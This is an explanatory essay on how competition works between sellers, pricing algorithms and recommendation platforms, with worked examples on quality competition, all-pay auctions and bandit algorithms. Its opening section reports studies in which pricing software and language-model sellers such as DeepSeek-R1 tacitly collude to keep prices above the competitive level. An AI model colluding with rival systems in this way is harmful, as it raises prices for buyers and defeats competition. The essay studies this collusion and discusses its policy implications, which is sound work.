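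In areas with two stations, margins rose if both had adopted the software and did not change if only one had. Assad and her co-authors put the increase at 28% in an earlier draft. A later version, which Harrington (2024) quotes, reports that in areas with three stations, margins rose only if all three had adopted it.

Tacit collusion between programs would produce this pattern, whereas software that merely helped a station predict demand should raise its margin whatever the rival did. But Harrington notes that many German stations adopted software from one developer, a2i Systems. If competing stations used the same product, its design could have raised prices without either program learning to punish the other. It is hard to tell these two explanations apart using data on prices and margins.

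### How fragile is collusion between programs?

Most of the simulations pair two sellers with the same software and the same goals. Keppo, Li and colleagues argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) that real competitors differ in ways that make collusion harder. For example, a seller that is much less patient than its rival gains more from undercutting. A seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably punish a price cut.

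They tested this with DeepSeek-R1, a language model anyone can download, and varied one feature at a time. They instructed patient sellers to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted sellers to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
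| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient model, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

The two short-sighted models priced as theory predicts for a single sale. Differences in patience or data cut the price increase by more than half, and a fifth seller nearly eliminated it. Differences in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues found the same main pattern with GPT-5-mini, whose prices also responded to an instruction to avoid collusion.

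Their title slightly overstates their results. Buyers still pay more when prices are 7–10% above the competitive level, and three identical models charged even more than two. In Dufwenberg and Gneezy's experiment, by contrast, adding a third student brought the winning price down almost to the minimum. Fish and colleagues also tested sellers with different software and still found prices above the competitive level. The two studies are compatible if differences between sellers reduce collusion without always ending it.

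Keppo and colleagues suggest that competition authorities should pay attention to whether a merger would give sellers the same pricing goals, and to arrangements that let rivals share data. Their results also suggest that a second seller helps a buyer more when its software works differently from the first seller's than when it is a copy.

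## Competing on quality instead of price

Search engines and many other online services are free, so they cannot undercut each other on price. They can still compete, for example by giving more accurate answers or showing fewer advertisements. Bertrand's argument applies to these markets if sellers compete on the benefit they offer, which is what the product is worth to the buyer minus what the buyer gives up for it.

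In the original example, a seller who asks 80 for a good worth 100 offers a benefit of 20. Since the good costs 60 to supply, a seller who offers a benefit of u earns

r(u) = 40 − u

if the buyer accepts. Cutting the price from 80 to 79 means raising the offer from 20 to 21. The sellers outbid each other until r(u) is zero, which happens at a benefit of 40 and a price of 60.

The same reasoning works whenever r(u) falls smoothly as u rises and reaches zero at some benefit u*, beyond which an offer would lose money. In *Competitive Price Discrimination* (2001), Armstrong and Vickers treat firms as suppliers of benefit and find that the outcome depends on how profit per customer varies with the benefit each customer receives. Price is then only one of several things a seller can adjust. In *Data and Competition* (2024), de Cornière and Taylor apply the approach to quality and to how much advertising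 a media firm shows its viewers.

Suppose two identical video services each cost 30 per viewer to run and would be worth 100 to a viewer without advertisements. Each minute of advertising earns a service 1 and annoys the viewer as much as paying 2 would. Competition brings both services down to 30 minutes of advertising, which just covers the cost, and the viewer gains 40. If better targeting raises the revenue to 1.50 a minute, 20 minutes cover the cost and the viewer gains 60.

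When the services are identical, anything that lets both sellers earn more at a given level of benefit helps the viewer, because it raises the benefit at which they break even. The effect is less certain when viewers have private tastes and the sellers keep a margin. As de Cornière and Taylor explain, better data make each viewer more valuable, so firms try harder to attract them. But data can also make it more profitable to reduce the benefit to viewers a firm already has, for example by adding another minute of advertising.

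### Choosing price and quality together

Suppose two carpenters compete to make a table for one buyer. A table of quality q costs q to make and is worth 20√q to the buyer, so each extra unit of quality adds less value than the one before. Each carpenter offers a price and a quality, and only the one who gets the order makes a table.

To offer a benefit of u, a joiner charges 20√q − u and earns

20√q − q − u.

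For any u, this profit is largest when the last unit of quality adds as much value as it costs, which happens when 10/√q = 1, so q is 100. The table is then worth 200, and the joiner earns 100 − u. The joiners therefore outbid each other until both offer a quality of 100 at a price of 100, and the buyer gains 100.

Competition rules out any quality other than 100. If a joiner offers a quality of 64 at its cost of 64, the buyer gains 96. The rival can offer a quality of 100 for 103, which gives the buyer 97 and earns the rival 3. The same offer beats a quality of 144 sold at its cost of 144, which also gives the buyer 96.

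A joiner with no rival would make the same table and charge 200 for it. A second joiner lowers the price but doesn't change the quality, because even a lone seller who knows exactly what quality is worth to the buyer earns the most by making the difference between the table's value to the buyer and its cost as large as possible.

This case fits work done to order, such as building or catering, where the seller spends most of the money after winning the job. Some public buyers hold such tenders and score each bid on price and quality using a formula they announce beforehand. The formula has to match what the buyer wants. If the joiners' buyer credited quality with 24√q instead of 20√q, both would offer a quality of 144 at a price of 144, and the buyer would gain 96 instead of 100.

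### When the price is fixed

Suppose a regulator fixes the price of a table at 144. The joiners can then compete only by improving the table, and each would rather do so than lose the order, until quality reaches 144 and neither makes a profit. The table is worth 240 to the buyer, who gains 96. Competition has pushed quality too far, since raising it from 100 to 144 cost 44 and added only 40 to the table's value. The buyer would prefer the table of quality 100 and 44 in cash.

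| Fixed price | Quality two sellers offer | Worth to the buyer | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 160 | 96 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 144 | 144 | 240 | 96 |
| 225 | 225 | 300 | 75 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

The sellers make no profit at any of these prices, so the regulator's choice of price decides only how much quality the buyer has to pay for. A second seller still helps the buyer a great deal, because at a price of 144 a lone joiner would make the worst table the buyer would accept, with a quality of about 52, and the buyer would gain nothing.

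American airlines competed under similar conditions for forty years. From 1938 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly each route. In 1958, two airlines carried almost all the passengers on 57 of the hundred largest routes. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) cites an estimate that fares in 1968 were between 20% and nearly 100% above competitive long-run costs. Yet the airlines made no unusual profits, because they spent the extra revenue on newer planes, meals and, above all, more frequent flights. Alfred Kahn, an economist who later chaired the Board, wrote in 1971 that if regulation keeps price above marginal cost, competition "will tend to raise cost to the level of price". When the Board raised fares to restore profits, the airlines added flights, which raised their average costs instead of their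 profits.

Many of these flights were half empty. In the early 1960s, planes on routes within California, where the Board had no authority, were more than 71% full, over 15 percentage points more than on regulated routes. A ticket from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $11.43, while the cheapest from Boston to Washington, a route 59 miles longer, cost $24.65. Studies that put a value on passengers' time found that regulated flights were emptier than passengers would have wanted, except on fairly short routes with a single airline. This matches the overshooting in the example. But planes were also emptier on routes with more airlines, which the example doesn't predict, because two sellers already spend the whole price on quality.

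In 1978 Congress passed a law ending the Board's control of fares. By 2011 average fares were about 26% below what the Board's old formula would have set. The formula assumed that planes were 55% full, but by 2011 they were 83% full. Borenstein and Rose calculate that adjusting for this would lower the formula fare by 27%, which would account for the entire saving. On that rough estimate, passengers got cheaper tickets in exchange for fuller planes.

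Governments that pay hospitals a fixed fee for each treatment hope that competition will improve care in the same way. An OECD review describes research that found fewer deaths after a British reform gave patients more choice of hospital. Later work on the same reform found a clear reduction in deaths among hip fracture patients but less consistent effects for heart attacks and strokes. In Norway, hospitals in more competitive areas reduced mortality on some measures and shortened stays, but readmitted slightly more patients.

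These mixed results may have a theoretical explanation. *Hospital Competition and Quality with Regulated Prices* (2009) assumes that hospitals care about their patients as well as money, and finds that competition can then raise or lower quality. A hospital that cares about its patients may already provide treatment that costs more than the fee it receives. Each additional patient then adds to its losses, so it has less reason to improve its care if doing so would attract patients from a rival.

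### When better quality costs nothing

Some improvements cost a seller nothing extra. Suppose two websites can each use one of three page layouts, worth 50, 70 and 90 to a user and all equally cheap to run. An advertiser pays 10 to whichever site the user visits. If both sites use the layout worth 70, each earns 5 on average, and a site that switches to the best layout earns 10. In equilibrium both use the best layout. The user gets the best service available, but the sites still earn 5 each on average, because neither can offer a better layout than the other.

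This result is more robust than the one for prices, where charging marginal cost is weakly dominated. A site always does at least as well with the best layout as with any other, and sometimes better, so it doesn't need to predict what its rival will do.

The sites also have nothing to gain from collusion. If both agreed to use the worst layout, they would still split the same 10 per visit. A site that always uses the best layout earns at least 5 a visit whatever its rival does. The threat of a later quality war therefore can't deter it from improving its service, however patient both sites are.

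A platform choosing among algorithms that cost the same to run is in much the same position. The result depends on every choice earning the platform the same amount per user. If the layout that users like best leaves less room for advertisements, offering a better service costs the platform revenue, and the choice is again like setting a price.

### When both sellers pay in advance

A seller pays to develop an algorithm before any user can try it, and can't get the money back if the buyer goes elsewhere. The same is true of the entry costs that keep a second seller out of a market, but here each seller chooses how much to spend, and the one that spends more has the better product. Economists call this contest an all-pay auction, because every bidder pays its bid and only the highest bidder wins the prize.

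Suppose the winner will earn 100 from the buyer and has no further costs. If both sellers spend 40 on development, each earns 10 on average. If one raises its spending to 41, it wins and earns 59. But if both spent 100, each would lose 50 on average and would do better to spend nothing. If one spent 100 and the other nothing, the first could win with far less. No pair of fixed amounts is an equilibrium.

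In equilibrium, each seller picks its spending at random, with every amount between 0 and 100 equally likely. For a prize of r, a seller who spends x then beats its rival with probability x/r, so its average profit is

r × (x/r) − x = 0.

A seller earns zero on average from spending any amount up to r, so neither seller has a reason to change. Each spends r/2 on average. The winner's spending, the larger of two random draws, averages two thirds of r, and the loser's averages one third. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) prove in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that two equally placed bidders have no other equilibrium.

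Two sellers are therefore still enough to eliminate profit, but the buyer gets less for the money. Suppose the buyer pays a fixed 144 for the better product, and spending x on development produces a product worth 20√x to the buyer. When only the winner had to pay for quality, the buyer gained 96. In the contest, where both sellers pay for development, the better product is worth 192 on average, so the buyer gains 48. The sellers still spend a total of 144 on average, but a third of that goes into the losing product.

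Adding sellers makes the buyer worse off. Baye and colleagues show that the sellers' total spending still equals the prize on average, and when all the sellers behave alike, more of that spending goes into losing products.

| Number of sellers | Winner's average spending, fixed price of 144 | Buyer's average gain, fixed price of 144 | Buyer's average gain if sellers set prices after development |
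|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 48 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 86.4 | 36 | 60 |
| 10 | 75.8 | 21.5 | 52.6 |

With three or more sellers, there are also equilibria in which the sellers behave differently from one another. For example, one of three may spend nothing, and the other two then act as if it did not exist.

The last column of the table describes sellers who develop their products, see each other's results and then compete on price. If seller 1's product is worth 150 and seller 2's is worth 110, seller 1 makes the sale at 40, and the buyer gains 110. A seller therefore earns a large margin only if its product is clearly better than its rival's. In equilibrium, each of two sellers spends at most 100, and the chance that it spends less than x is √x/10. Against such a rival, a seller who spends x earns back x on average. The buyer always gains the value of the second-best product, which averages 66.7.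 The best fixed price in this example, 64, gives the buyer an average gain of only 64.

Che and Gale (2003) reach a similar conclusion in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, which studies buyers who can't write a contract that specifies the quality of an invention. They find that in a large class of contests, the buyer does best by inviting exactly two suppliers to innovate and then bid. If one supplier is more efficient, the buyer should handicap it.

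The all-pay auction shows why handicapping the stronger seller might help the buyer. Suppose the buyer is worth 100 to seller 1 but only 60 to seller 2. Seller 2 will never spend more than 60, so seller 1 picks an amount between 0 and 60 at random, all equally likely. Seller 2 spends nothing 40% of the time and otherwise does the same. Seller 1 earns 40 on average, the difference between the two values, just as a seller with lower costs keeps the cost difference under price competition. The winner spends 36 on average, compared with 40 if the buyer were worth 60 to both. Seller 1's advantage discourages seller 2, so seller 1 can spend less than it would against an equal rival.

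Contests of this kind have produced better algorithms. According to Columbia Business School, Netflix offered $1 million in 2006 for an algorithm that improved its film recommendations by 10%, and the team BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the prize in 2009. The other entrants also put work into their attempts. The contest was partly a race because Netflix set a target instead of rewarding the best entry on a given date.

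Developers of AI language models compete in a similar way, but without a formal prize. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers who pay to improve their systems at tasks such as mathematics, coding and science, and who try to win as many head-to-head comparisons with rival systems as possible. Each developer bears its costs whether it wins or loses. But the stronger system can still lose a comparison, so spending slightly more than a rival doesn't secure every user, much as a small price cut doesn't secure a buyer with a private taste. The paper finds that developers build similar capabilities, while usage has spread more widely among them.

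## One user choosing between two algorithms

A recommendation algorithm can improve with use because it learns what the user likes, but to learn this it may have to recommend things the user might not like. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) studies two platforms that compete for users by choosing algorithms of this kind. Most of the paper concerns markets with many users, but it begins with a single user. In that case, competition gives the user the best service that either platform could provide.

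### What an algorithm does

Suppose an app recommends one of two restaurants for lunch today and again tomorrow. The old restaurant is the safe option, and a meal there is worth 0.5 to the user. The new one is risky. It has a 0.4 probability of being good, in which case every meal there is worth 1, and otherwise every meal there is worth 0. Neither the user nor the app knows whether it is good. A first meal at the new restaurant is worth 0.4 on average, less than one at the old restaurant, but it shows which restaurant is better for tomorrow.

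Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, whose odds a gambler can learn only by playing, and they call the options "arms". Nobody knows at the start how good each arm is, but everyone knows how likely each possibility is. When the user follows a recommendation, the platform sees how good the recommended arm was and updates its beliefs. A bandit algorithm is a rule for choosing repeatedly among arms while learning from the results.

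In the model, an algorithm takes the platform's current beliefs about every arm and gives the probability of recommending each one. With two restaurants, the beliefs are just one number, p, the chance that the new restaurant is good. An algorithm is then a function f(p), the probability of recommending the new restaurant. The platform starts at p = 0.4. If the user eats at the new restaurant, p moves to 1 or 0. If the user eats at the old one, p stays at 0.4, so f(p) is the same tomorrow as today.

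| Algorithm | f(0.4) | f(1) | f(0) | Average value today | Average value tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always old | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.556 | 1.016 |
| Try new first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Always new | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The greedy algorithm recommends whichever restaurant looks better for the next meal. It never tries the new restaurant, so it never switches to it, even if the food there is good. Thompson sampling, a standard method, recommends each restaurant with the probability that it is the better one. The fourth algorithm tries the new restaurant today. Tomorrow it sends the user back if the meal was good, which happens 40% of the time, and to the old restaurant if it wasn't. Tomorrow's meal is therefore worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average.

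Jagadeesan and colleagues write R_A(n) for the expected benefit to each user of algorithm A when n users share it and supply its data. The last column of the table shows R_A(1), the benefit with one user. The largest R_A(1) that any algorithm can reach is the single-user optimum, which is 1.1 here. An algorithm that tries the new restaurant today with probability q, and acts on whatever it learns, gives the user an expected benefit of 1 + 0.1q², so trying it for certain is best.

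A platform that already knew how good the new restaurant was could offer 0.7 a meal, or 1.4 over the two days. The single-user optimum is lower because the user can learn this only from their own meals. Over ten days, trying the new restaurant first gives 6.7, compared with 5 for always eating at the old one and 7 for a platform that knew from the start.

In the model, both platforms may also receive the same data from sources other than users, which can change which algorithm is best. If a newspaper review were certain to show tonight whether the new restaurant is better, the best algorithm would recommend the old restaurant today and follow the review tomorrow, for a total of 1.2. Trying the new restaurant first would still give only 1.1.

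The diner may also learn less from one meal than in this example. Suppose a good restaurant serves a meal worth 1 nine times in ten and a meal worth 0 otherwise, and a bad one does the reverse. After a good first meal p rises from 0.4 to about 0.86, and after a bad one it falls to about 0.07. Trying the new restaurant first is then worth 1.04, still more than always eating at the old one.

### The order of play

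The platforms commit to their algorithms, A₁ and A₂, at the same time. The user compares them and joins one for the whole period. The recommendations begin only after the user joins.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, use the same order for companies that offer AI models. They argue that training a model takes much more time and money than choosing one, so users can try out the models after the companies have fixed them.

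A platform's payoff is the number of users it gets, which stands in for revenue from advertising or subscriptions. With one user, the payoff is 1 if the user joins and 0 if not. Jagadeesan and colleagues count the smallest number of users each platform could get when every user makes a best choice. If the two algorithms are equally good, the user might join either platform, so both payoffs are 0. A platform's payoff is therefore 1 only if its algorithm is strictly better than its rival's.

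The user quality level measures the outcome for users. It is the benefit a user receives once platforms and users have settled into equilibrium. If users could settle in several ways or receive different benefits, it is the lowest of those benefits. A single user joins the better platform, so the user quality level is the larger of the two platforms' values of R_A(1).

### Why the user gets the best algorithm

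Their first theorem is that, with one user, the user quality level equals the single-user optimum in every Nash equilibrium where neither platform randomises. The proof compares each platform's payoff with what it could get by switching to a best algorithm.

Let R* be the single-user optimum and A* an algorithm that reaches it. Suppose the user receives less than R* in some equilibrium. The user joins the better platform, so both platforms must offer less than R*.

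At least one platform then has a payoff of 0. If one algorithm is worse, its platform doesn't get the user. If the two are equally good, both platforms have a payoff of 0 under the worst-case rule.

Suppose a platform with a payoff of 0 switches to A*. Its rival still offers less than R*, so the user joins the platform that switched, and that platform's payoff rises to 1. The platform gained by changing only its own algorithm, so the original pair of algorithms was not an equilibrium. In equilibrium, the user therefore receives R*, the most any algorithm can give a single user.

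In the restaurant example, suppose both platforms always recommend the old restaurant, which is worth 1.0 to the user. If platform 1 switches to trying the new restaurant first, it offers an expected 1.1 and gets the user. On the first day, competition therefore forces one platform to recommend a restaurant that is probably bad. The user has a 60% chance of regretting the meal, but knew the odds when joining.

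The theorem holds whether the platforms keep their data separate or share it, because a single user's data come from one platform only.

An equilibrium exists only if there is a best algorithm. Suppose a regulator required every algorithm to leave some chance, however small, of recommending the old restaurant today. Whatever the platforms offered, one of them could win the user by making that chance a little smaller, so no pair of fixed choices would be an equilibrium. Similarly, a seller has no best price for undercutting a rival's price of 80 when prices can include any fraction of a penny.

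"Best" also means the best of the algorithms available to the platforms. If they could choose only among always old, greedy and Thompson sampling, the user would get Thompson sampling and a benefit of 1.016. Limiting the choice of algorithms causes no other problem. Price steps allowed equilibria slightly above cost, but a platform gives up nothing by offering better service, so it can switch directly to the best available algorithm.

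### When the algorithms are equally good

The worst-case rule is a cautious way to treat ties, and other rules allow different equilibria.

| Tie-breaking rule | Payoff to each platform in a tie | Pairs of algorithms in equilibrium | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for each platform | 0 | At least one is optimal | The single-user optimum |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | Both are optimal | The single-user optimum |
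| Best case for each platform | 1 | Any two that are equally good | Possibly much less |

Under the worst-case rule, one platform with an optimal algorithm is enough for an equilibrium. Suppose platform 1 tries the new restaurant first and platform 2 always recommends it, an algorithm worth only 0.8. Platform 1 gets the user and can't do better. Platform 2 gets nobody and can't gain by matching platform 1, because a tie also has a payoff of 0.

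If a fair coin breaks ties, platform 2 would gain by matching platform 1, since it would then get the user half the time. Both platforms must therefore use an optimal algorithm.

If the user breaks ties with a fair coin, the theorem also holds when the platforms choose their algorithms at random, as long as the user sees which algorithms were chosen before joining. Each platform can get the user at least half the time by always using A*, and the two payoffs add up to 1, so in any equilibrium each platform gets exactly half. If one platform sometimes used a worse algorithm, the other could get more than half by always using A*, so neither platform ever uses a worse algorithm in equilibrium.

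Choosing an algorithm at random is different from using one that makes random recommendations, such as Thompson sampling. In the first case, the user learns which algorithm the platform picked before deciding whether to join. Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) draw this distinction in *Competing Bandits*, a study of two firms that learn from their users.

The best-case rule gives each platform the largest number of users it could end up with. In a tie, both platforms then get a payoff of 1, so neither gains by improving. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that any matching pair of algorithms would be an equilibrium. For example, both platforms could always recommend the new restaurant, and the user would get 0.8. The same thing happened in the price game when tied sellers both made a full sale. The rule is unrealistic with one user because it counts the same person on both platforms.

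A user who always picks platform 1 when the offers are equal would still get the best algorithm. Platform 1 has to offer 1.1, because platform 2 could win the user by beating any lower offer. But this bias can be harmful when users arrive one after another. Aridor and colleagues show that a firm that wins every tie can then keep all the users without ever learning, because its rival never gets the data it needs to improve.

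### A user who cares only about today

The single-user optimum depends on how much the user values the future. Suppose tomorrow's meal counts d times as much as today's. The best algorithm that tries the new restaurant is then worth 0.4 + 0.7d, and always eating at the old one is worth 0.5 + 0.5d. Trying the new restaurant is better if

0.2d > 0.1,

or d greater than 1/2.

If the user cares only about today, d is zero, and the old restaurant is better, at 0.5 to 0.4. A platform that recommended the new restaurant would lose the user, so competition keeps the platforms from experimenting. The theorem still holds, because the user gets the best meal available today.

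| Weight on tomorrow's meal | Try new first | Always old | What competition brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Old restaurant |
| 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.625 | Old restaurant |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Either |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 | New restaurant first |

At a weight of 0.25, the greedy algorithm is as good as always recommending the old restaurant, because that is what it does on both days.

Aridor and colleagues find a similar result for users who arrive one at a time and use the service once. If each user joins the firm that offers the higher expected reward and breaks ties with a fair coin, the only equilibrium is for both firms to use the greedy algorithm. They consider this a poor outcome because the firms don't experiment in ways that would help later users. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that it can also count as a success for competition, since a user who comes only once would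 want greedy recommendations.

The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) warns that experimenting can damage a platform's performance and reputation in the short term and so drive users away. The one-user model leaves out that danger because the user joins for the whole period and takes tomorrow's better meal into account. When d is above 1/2, a platform attracts this user by experimenting.

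### Compared with a price cut

In the published version of the paper, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2023) compare their theorem with Bertrand competition because two firms are enough in both. But a seller who cuts its price from 80 to 79 earns 1 less on the sale, while a platform that raises its algorithm's value to the user from 1.0 to 1.1 gives up nothing.

This makes A* weakly dominant, like the best page layout, because a platform never does worse with it than with another algorithm and sometimes does better. For example, if the rival offers 1.05, A* gets the user, but always recommending the old restaurant doesn't. In Bertrand competition, by contrast, pricing at marginal cost is weakly dominated, as Kartik observes.

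Ruling out weakly dominated choices removes the only equilibrium of the price game with equal costs. In the platform game under the worst-case rule, it removes the equilibria in which the losing platform uses a poor algorithm but leaves those in which both platforms use an optimal one.

In Bertrand's equilibrium, the seller who gets the buyer makes no profit on the sale. When both platforms use an optimal algorithm, each has a worst-case payoff of 0, which Jagadeesan and colleagues liken to the zero profit of price competition. But the user still joins one of the platforms, and that platform gets a payoff of 1. As with the page layouts, competition gives the user the best service without removing the sellers' profit.

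If there were only one platform, the user would join it whatever algorithm it used, as long as the service was better than nothing. A lone seller charges 100 because a lower price would reduce its profit. A lone platform has no such reason to offer a poor algorithm, but also no reason to offer a good one. Competition from a second platform gives it that reason, and adding a third would not change the result.

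The platforms may also differ in ability. Suppose platform 2 can only recommend the old restaurant, while platform 1 can use any algorithm. Platform 1 wins with Thompson sampling, which is worth 1.016 to the user, and would neither gain nor lose by offering 1.1 instead. The user is therefore guaranteed only 1.0, the best platform 2 can offer, just as a buyer facing sellers with unequal costs pays the second-lowest cost.

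### What the theorem assumes about the user and the platforms

The user has to know the expected benefit of each algorithm. This takes more than knowing a price, because the user must work out what the algorithm will do after every possible result. In the example, an app that begins with a probably bad recommendation is worth 1.1 over two days, while one that begins with a decent meal is worth 1.0. A user who judged the apps by today's meal alone would wrongly pick the second.

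Each platform's commitment to its algorithm also matters. Once the user has joined, a platform's payoff is 1 whatever it recommends, so it has no reason to keep its promise, though it may have no reason to break it either. A user who wasn't sure the platform would try the new restaurant and act on the result could not count on the 1.1.

Another assumption is that the user can't switch platforms. Suppose platform 1 always recommends the new restaurant and platform 2 always recommends the old one. A user who has to stay with one platform averages 0.8 or 1.0. A user who can switch starts with platform 1, stays if the meal is good and otherwise moves to platform 2, and averages 1.1. This user does the learning that neither algorithm does, and so gets the single-user optimum, which neither platform provides alone. The assumption fits a service with a long contract better than a free website that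 people can leave at any time.

Finally, a platform cares only whether the user joins, not which restaurant the user visits. If the new restaurant paid platforms for each visit, a platform could lose money by offering a better service, and the best algorithm might no longer be weakly dominant. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which the companies care about what the user does and not about being chosen.

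## Many users whose data improve the algorithm

When several people use a platform, what it learns from one of them can help the others, so it serves its users better as their number grows. A seller with limited stock, by contrast, has less left for each extra customer. The benefit of joining a platform therefore depends on who else has joined, and competition between two platforms no longer guarantees the best algorithm, although it does for a single user.

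In the restaurant example, the old restaurant's meals are worth 0.5, and the new one's are worth 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Suppose ten people use the same app for lunch today and tomorrow. Today the app sends each of them to the new restaurant with probability q, independently of the others. If at least one goes, the app can recommend the better restaurant to everyone tomorrow, and those meals are worth 0.7 on average. If nobody goes, the app has no new data and uses q again.

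With n users, the benefit to each is

R_A(n) = 1.2 − 0.1q − (1 − q)ⁿ × (0.2 + 0.1q).

The 1.2 is the value of eating at the old restaurant today and knowing tomorrow which one is better. Eating at the new restaurant today is worth 0.1 less to a user, on average, than eating at the old one. The chance that nobody goes to the new one is (1 − q)ⁿ, and in that case tomorrow's meal is worth 0.2 + 0.1q less than if users knew which restaurant was better.

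| Chance of trying the new restaurant | 1 user | 2 users | 10 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 1.000 | 1.010 | 1.072 |
| 0.08 | 1.001 | 1.016 | 1.102 |
| 0.29 | 1.008 | 1.056 | 1.164 |
| 0.4 (Thompson sampling) | 1.016 | 1.074 | 1.159 |
| 1 | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 |

A lone user does best by always trying the new restaurant. If ten users all do this, they gain nothing from each other's data, because they all make the same experiment at once. They do best when each tries the new restaurant with a probability of about 0.29, since someone then almost always tries it while most of the others eat at the old one. The single-user optimum is therefore 1.1, and the global optimum is about 1.164.

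### Why nobody leaves a mediocre app

Suppose first that each platform sees only its own users' results. All ten users are on platform 1, which uses a probability of 0.08, and each expects 1.102. A user who moved to platform 2 would be its only source of data and could expect at most 1.1 there, whatever algorithm the platform used, so nobody moves.

The ten users would gain by moving together to a platform that uses 0.29, but the first to move would get only 1.008 if the others stayed. Platform 2 therefore can't count on winning anyone by improving its algorithm. Under the worst-case rule of Jagadeesan and colleagues, its payoff is 0 before and after the improvement. Less pessimistic platforms would behave the same way. If the ten were equally likely to gather on either platform, each platform would expect five users whether or not it improved its algorithm.

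The users gather on one platform. Suppose five are on each and both platforms use 0.08. Each user gets about 1.055, but a user who switched would be the sixth on the other platform and get about 1.066. In general, a split can last only if no user on either platform would gain by switching, which is impossible when each additional user makes a platform better.

Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude (Theorem 2) that every level from the single-user optimum to the global optimum occurs in some equilibrium. In the example, both platforms could use the same value, anywhere from 0.08 to 0.29, and neither could gain by changing. The theorem assumes that each algorithm either improves with every extra user or is unaffected by them, and that the available algorithms cover the range of benefits without gaps.

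Their Theorem 3 shows that no equilibrium in fixed algorithms gives users less than the single-user optimum. If both platforms used 0.05, the ten users would get 1.072 each on whichever platform they gathered. The empty platform could then switch to trying the new restaurant first. This would give even a lone user 1.1, so everyone would leave its rival.

The range between the floor and the global optimum widens as the number of users grows.

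| Users | Lowest equilibrium benefit | Smallest chance of trying the new restaurant that keeps the users | Highest benefit | Best chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.62 | 1.109 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.08 | 1.164 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.007 | 1.194 | 0.05 |

A platform with a hundred users can keep them all while hardly experimenting, because even if each user has only a very small chance of being sent to an unfamiliar restaurant, it is likely that one of them will go. If users care only about today's meal, the range of possible outcomes disappears again, because other users' data would arrive too late to help them.

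The floor also depends on how the users choose. If both platforms use 0.08 and every user picks one by tossing a coin, no user has a reason to choose differently, because the platforms are equally good. But the users then spread out across the platforms, and each gets about 1.059 on average, which is less than a lone user could get from the best algorithm. Jagadeesan and colleagues exclude such random choices from their main results and acknowledge that allowing them could reduce the users' benefit below the floor.

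### Arriving first

The order in which platforms open can decide which equilibrium the users get. Suppose platform 1 opens first and all ten users join. Platform 2 can then win a user only by offering that user alone more than platform 1 offers each of its ten. Platform 1 therefore keeps everyone with any algorithm worth at least 1.1, and the users may end up at the bottom of the range. A longer head start makes this worse, because if platform 1 already knows from earlier customers whether the new restaurant is good, it could offer 1.4 over the two days but would still need to offer only 1.1.

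Aridor and colleagues simulated a market in which 2,000 users arrive one at a time, and each picks the firm whose recent recommendations have gone better. In one set of problems, when both firms used Thompson sampling, a firm that entered 200 users late won 0.3% of the users who arrived after it entered. The early firm had both a better record and more data. When they erased the early firm's record but kept its data, the late firm still won only about 1%.

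Yet users did better in these simulations when one firm had a head start than when both started together. A firm without a rival can experiment without losing users, and it expects them to compare results once a rival arrives. When both firms started together, they often did best with the greedy algorithm, as they do in theory when each user comes only once. Adding more greedy firms didn't help users and in some cases left them slightly worse off.

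In Aridor's model, the early firm will lose users if its recommendations are worse than the newcomer's. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, the early firm has everyone's data from the start and users can't leave later, so only a very poor algorithm would hurt it.

### When the platforms share their data

If both platforms see every user's results, a platform can't make up for a poor algorithm by having more users. Competition may still fall short of the global optimum, because each user would now prefer that somebody else try the new restaurant.

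Suppose both platforms use the best shared probability, 0.29, and platform 2 switches to the greedy algorithm. A user who joins it eats at the old restaurant today, learns from the other nine, and gets 1.191 instead of 1.164. As more users follow, fewer remain to learn from. Users stop moving when nine are on platform 2 and one is on platform 1. The nine then get about 1.058 each, and the one gets 1.008. Platform 2 has won nine users, but all ten are worse off than before it switched.

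Economists call this free-riding. To see where it leads, suppose the apps take the day into account and don't try the new restaurant tomorrow, when the information would be useless. (If they treat both days alike, the example has no symmetric equilibrium, meaning one in which both platforms use the same algorithm.) Let z be the chance that none of the other nine users goes to the new restaurant today. A user who doesn't go there today gets 1.2 − 0.2z. A user who does gets 1.1, whatever the others do. These are equal when z is 1/2, which happens when each of the others goes with probability 0.074.

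In the only symmetric equilibrium, both platforms therefore use 0.074, and every user gets 1.1. Ten people who pool their data do no better than one person alone, although together they could each have had about 1.165.

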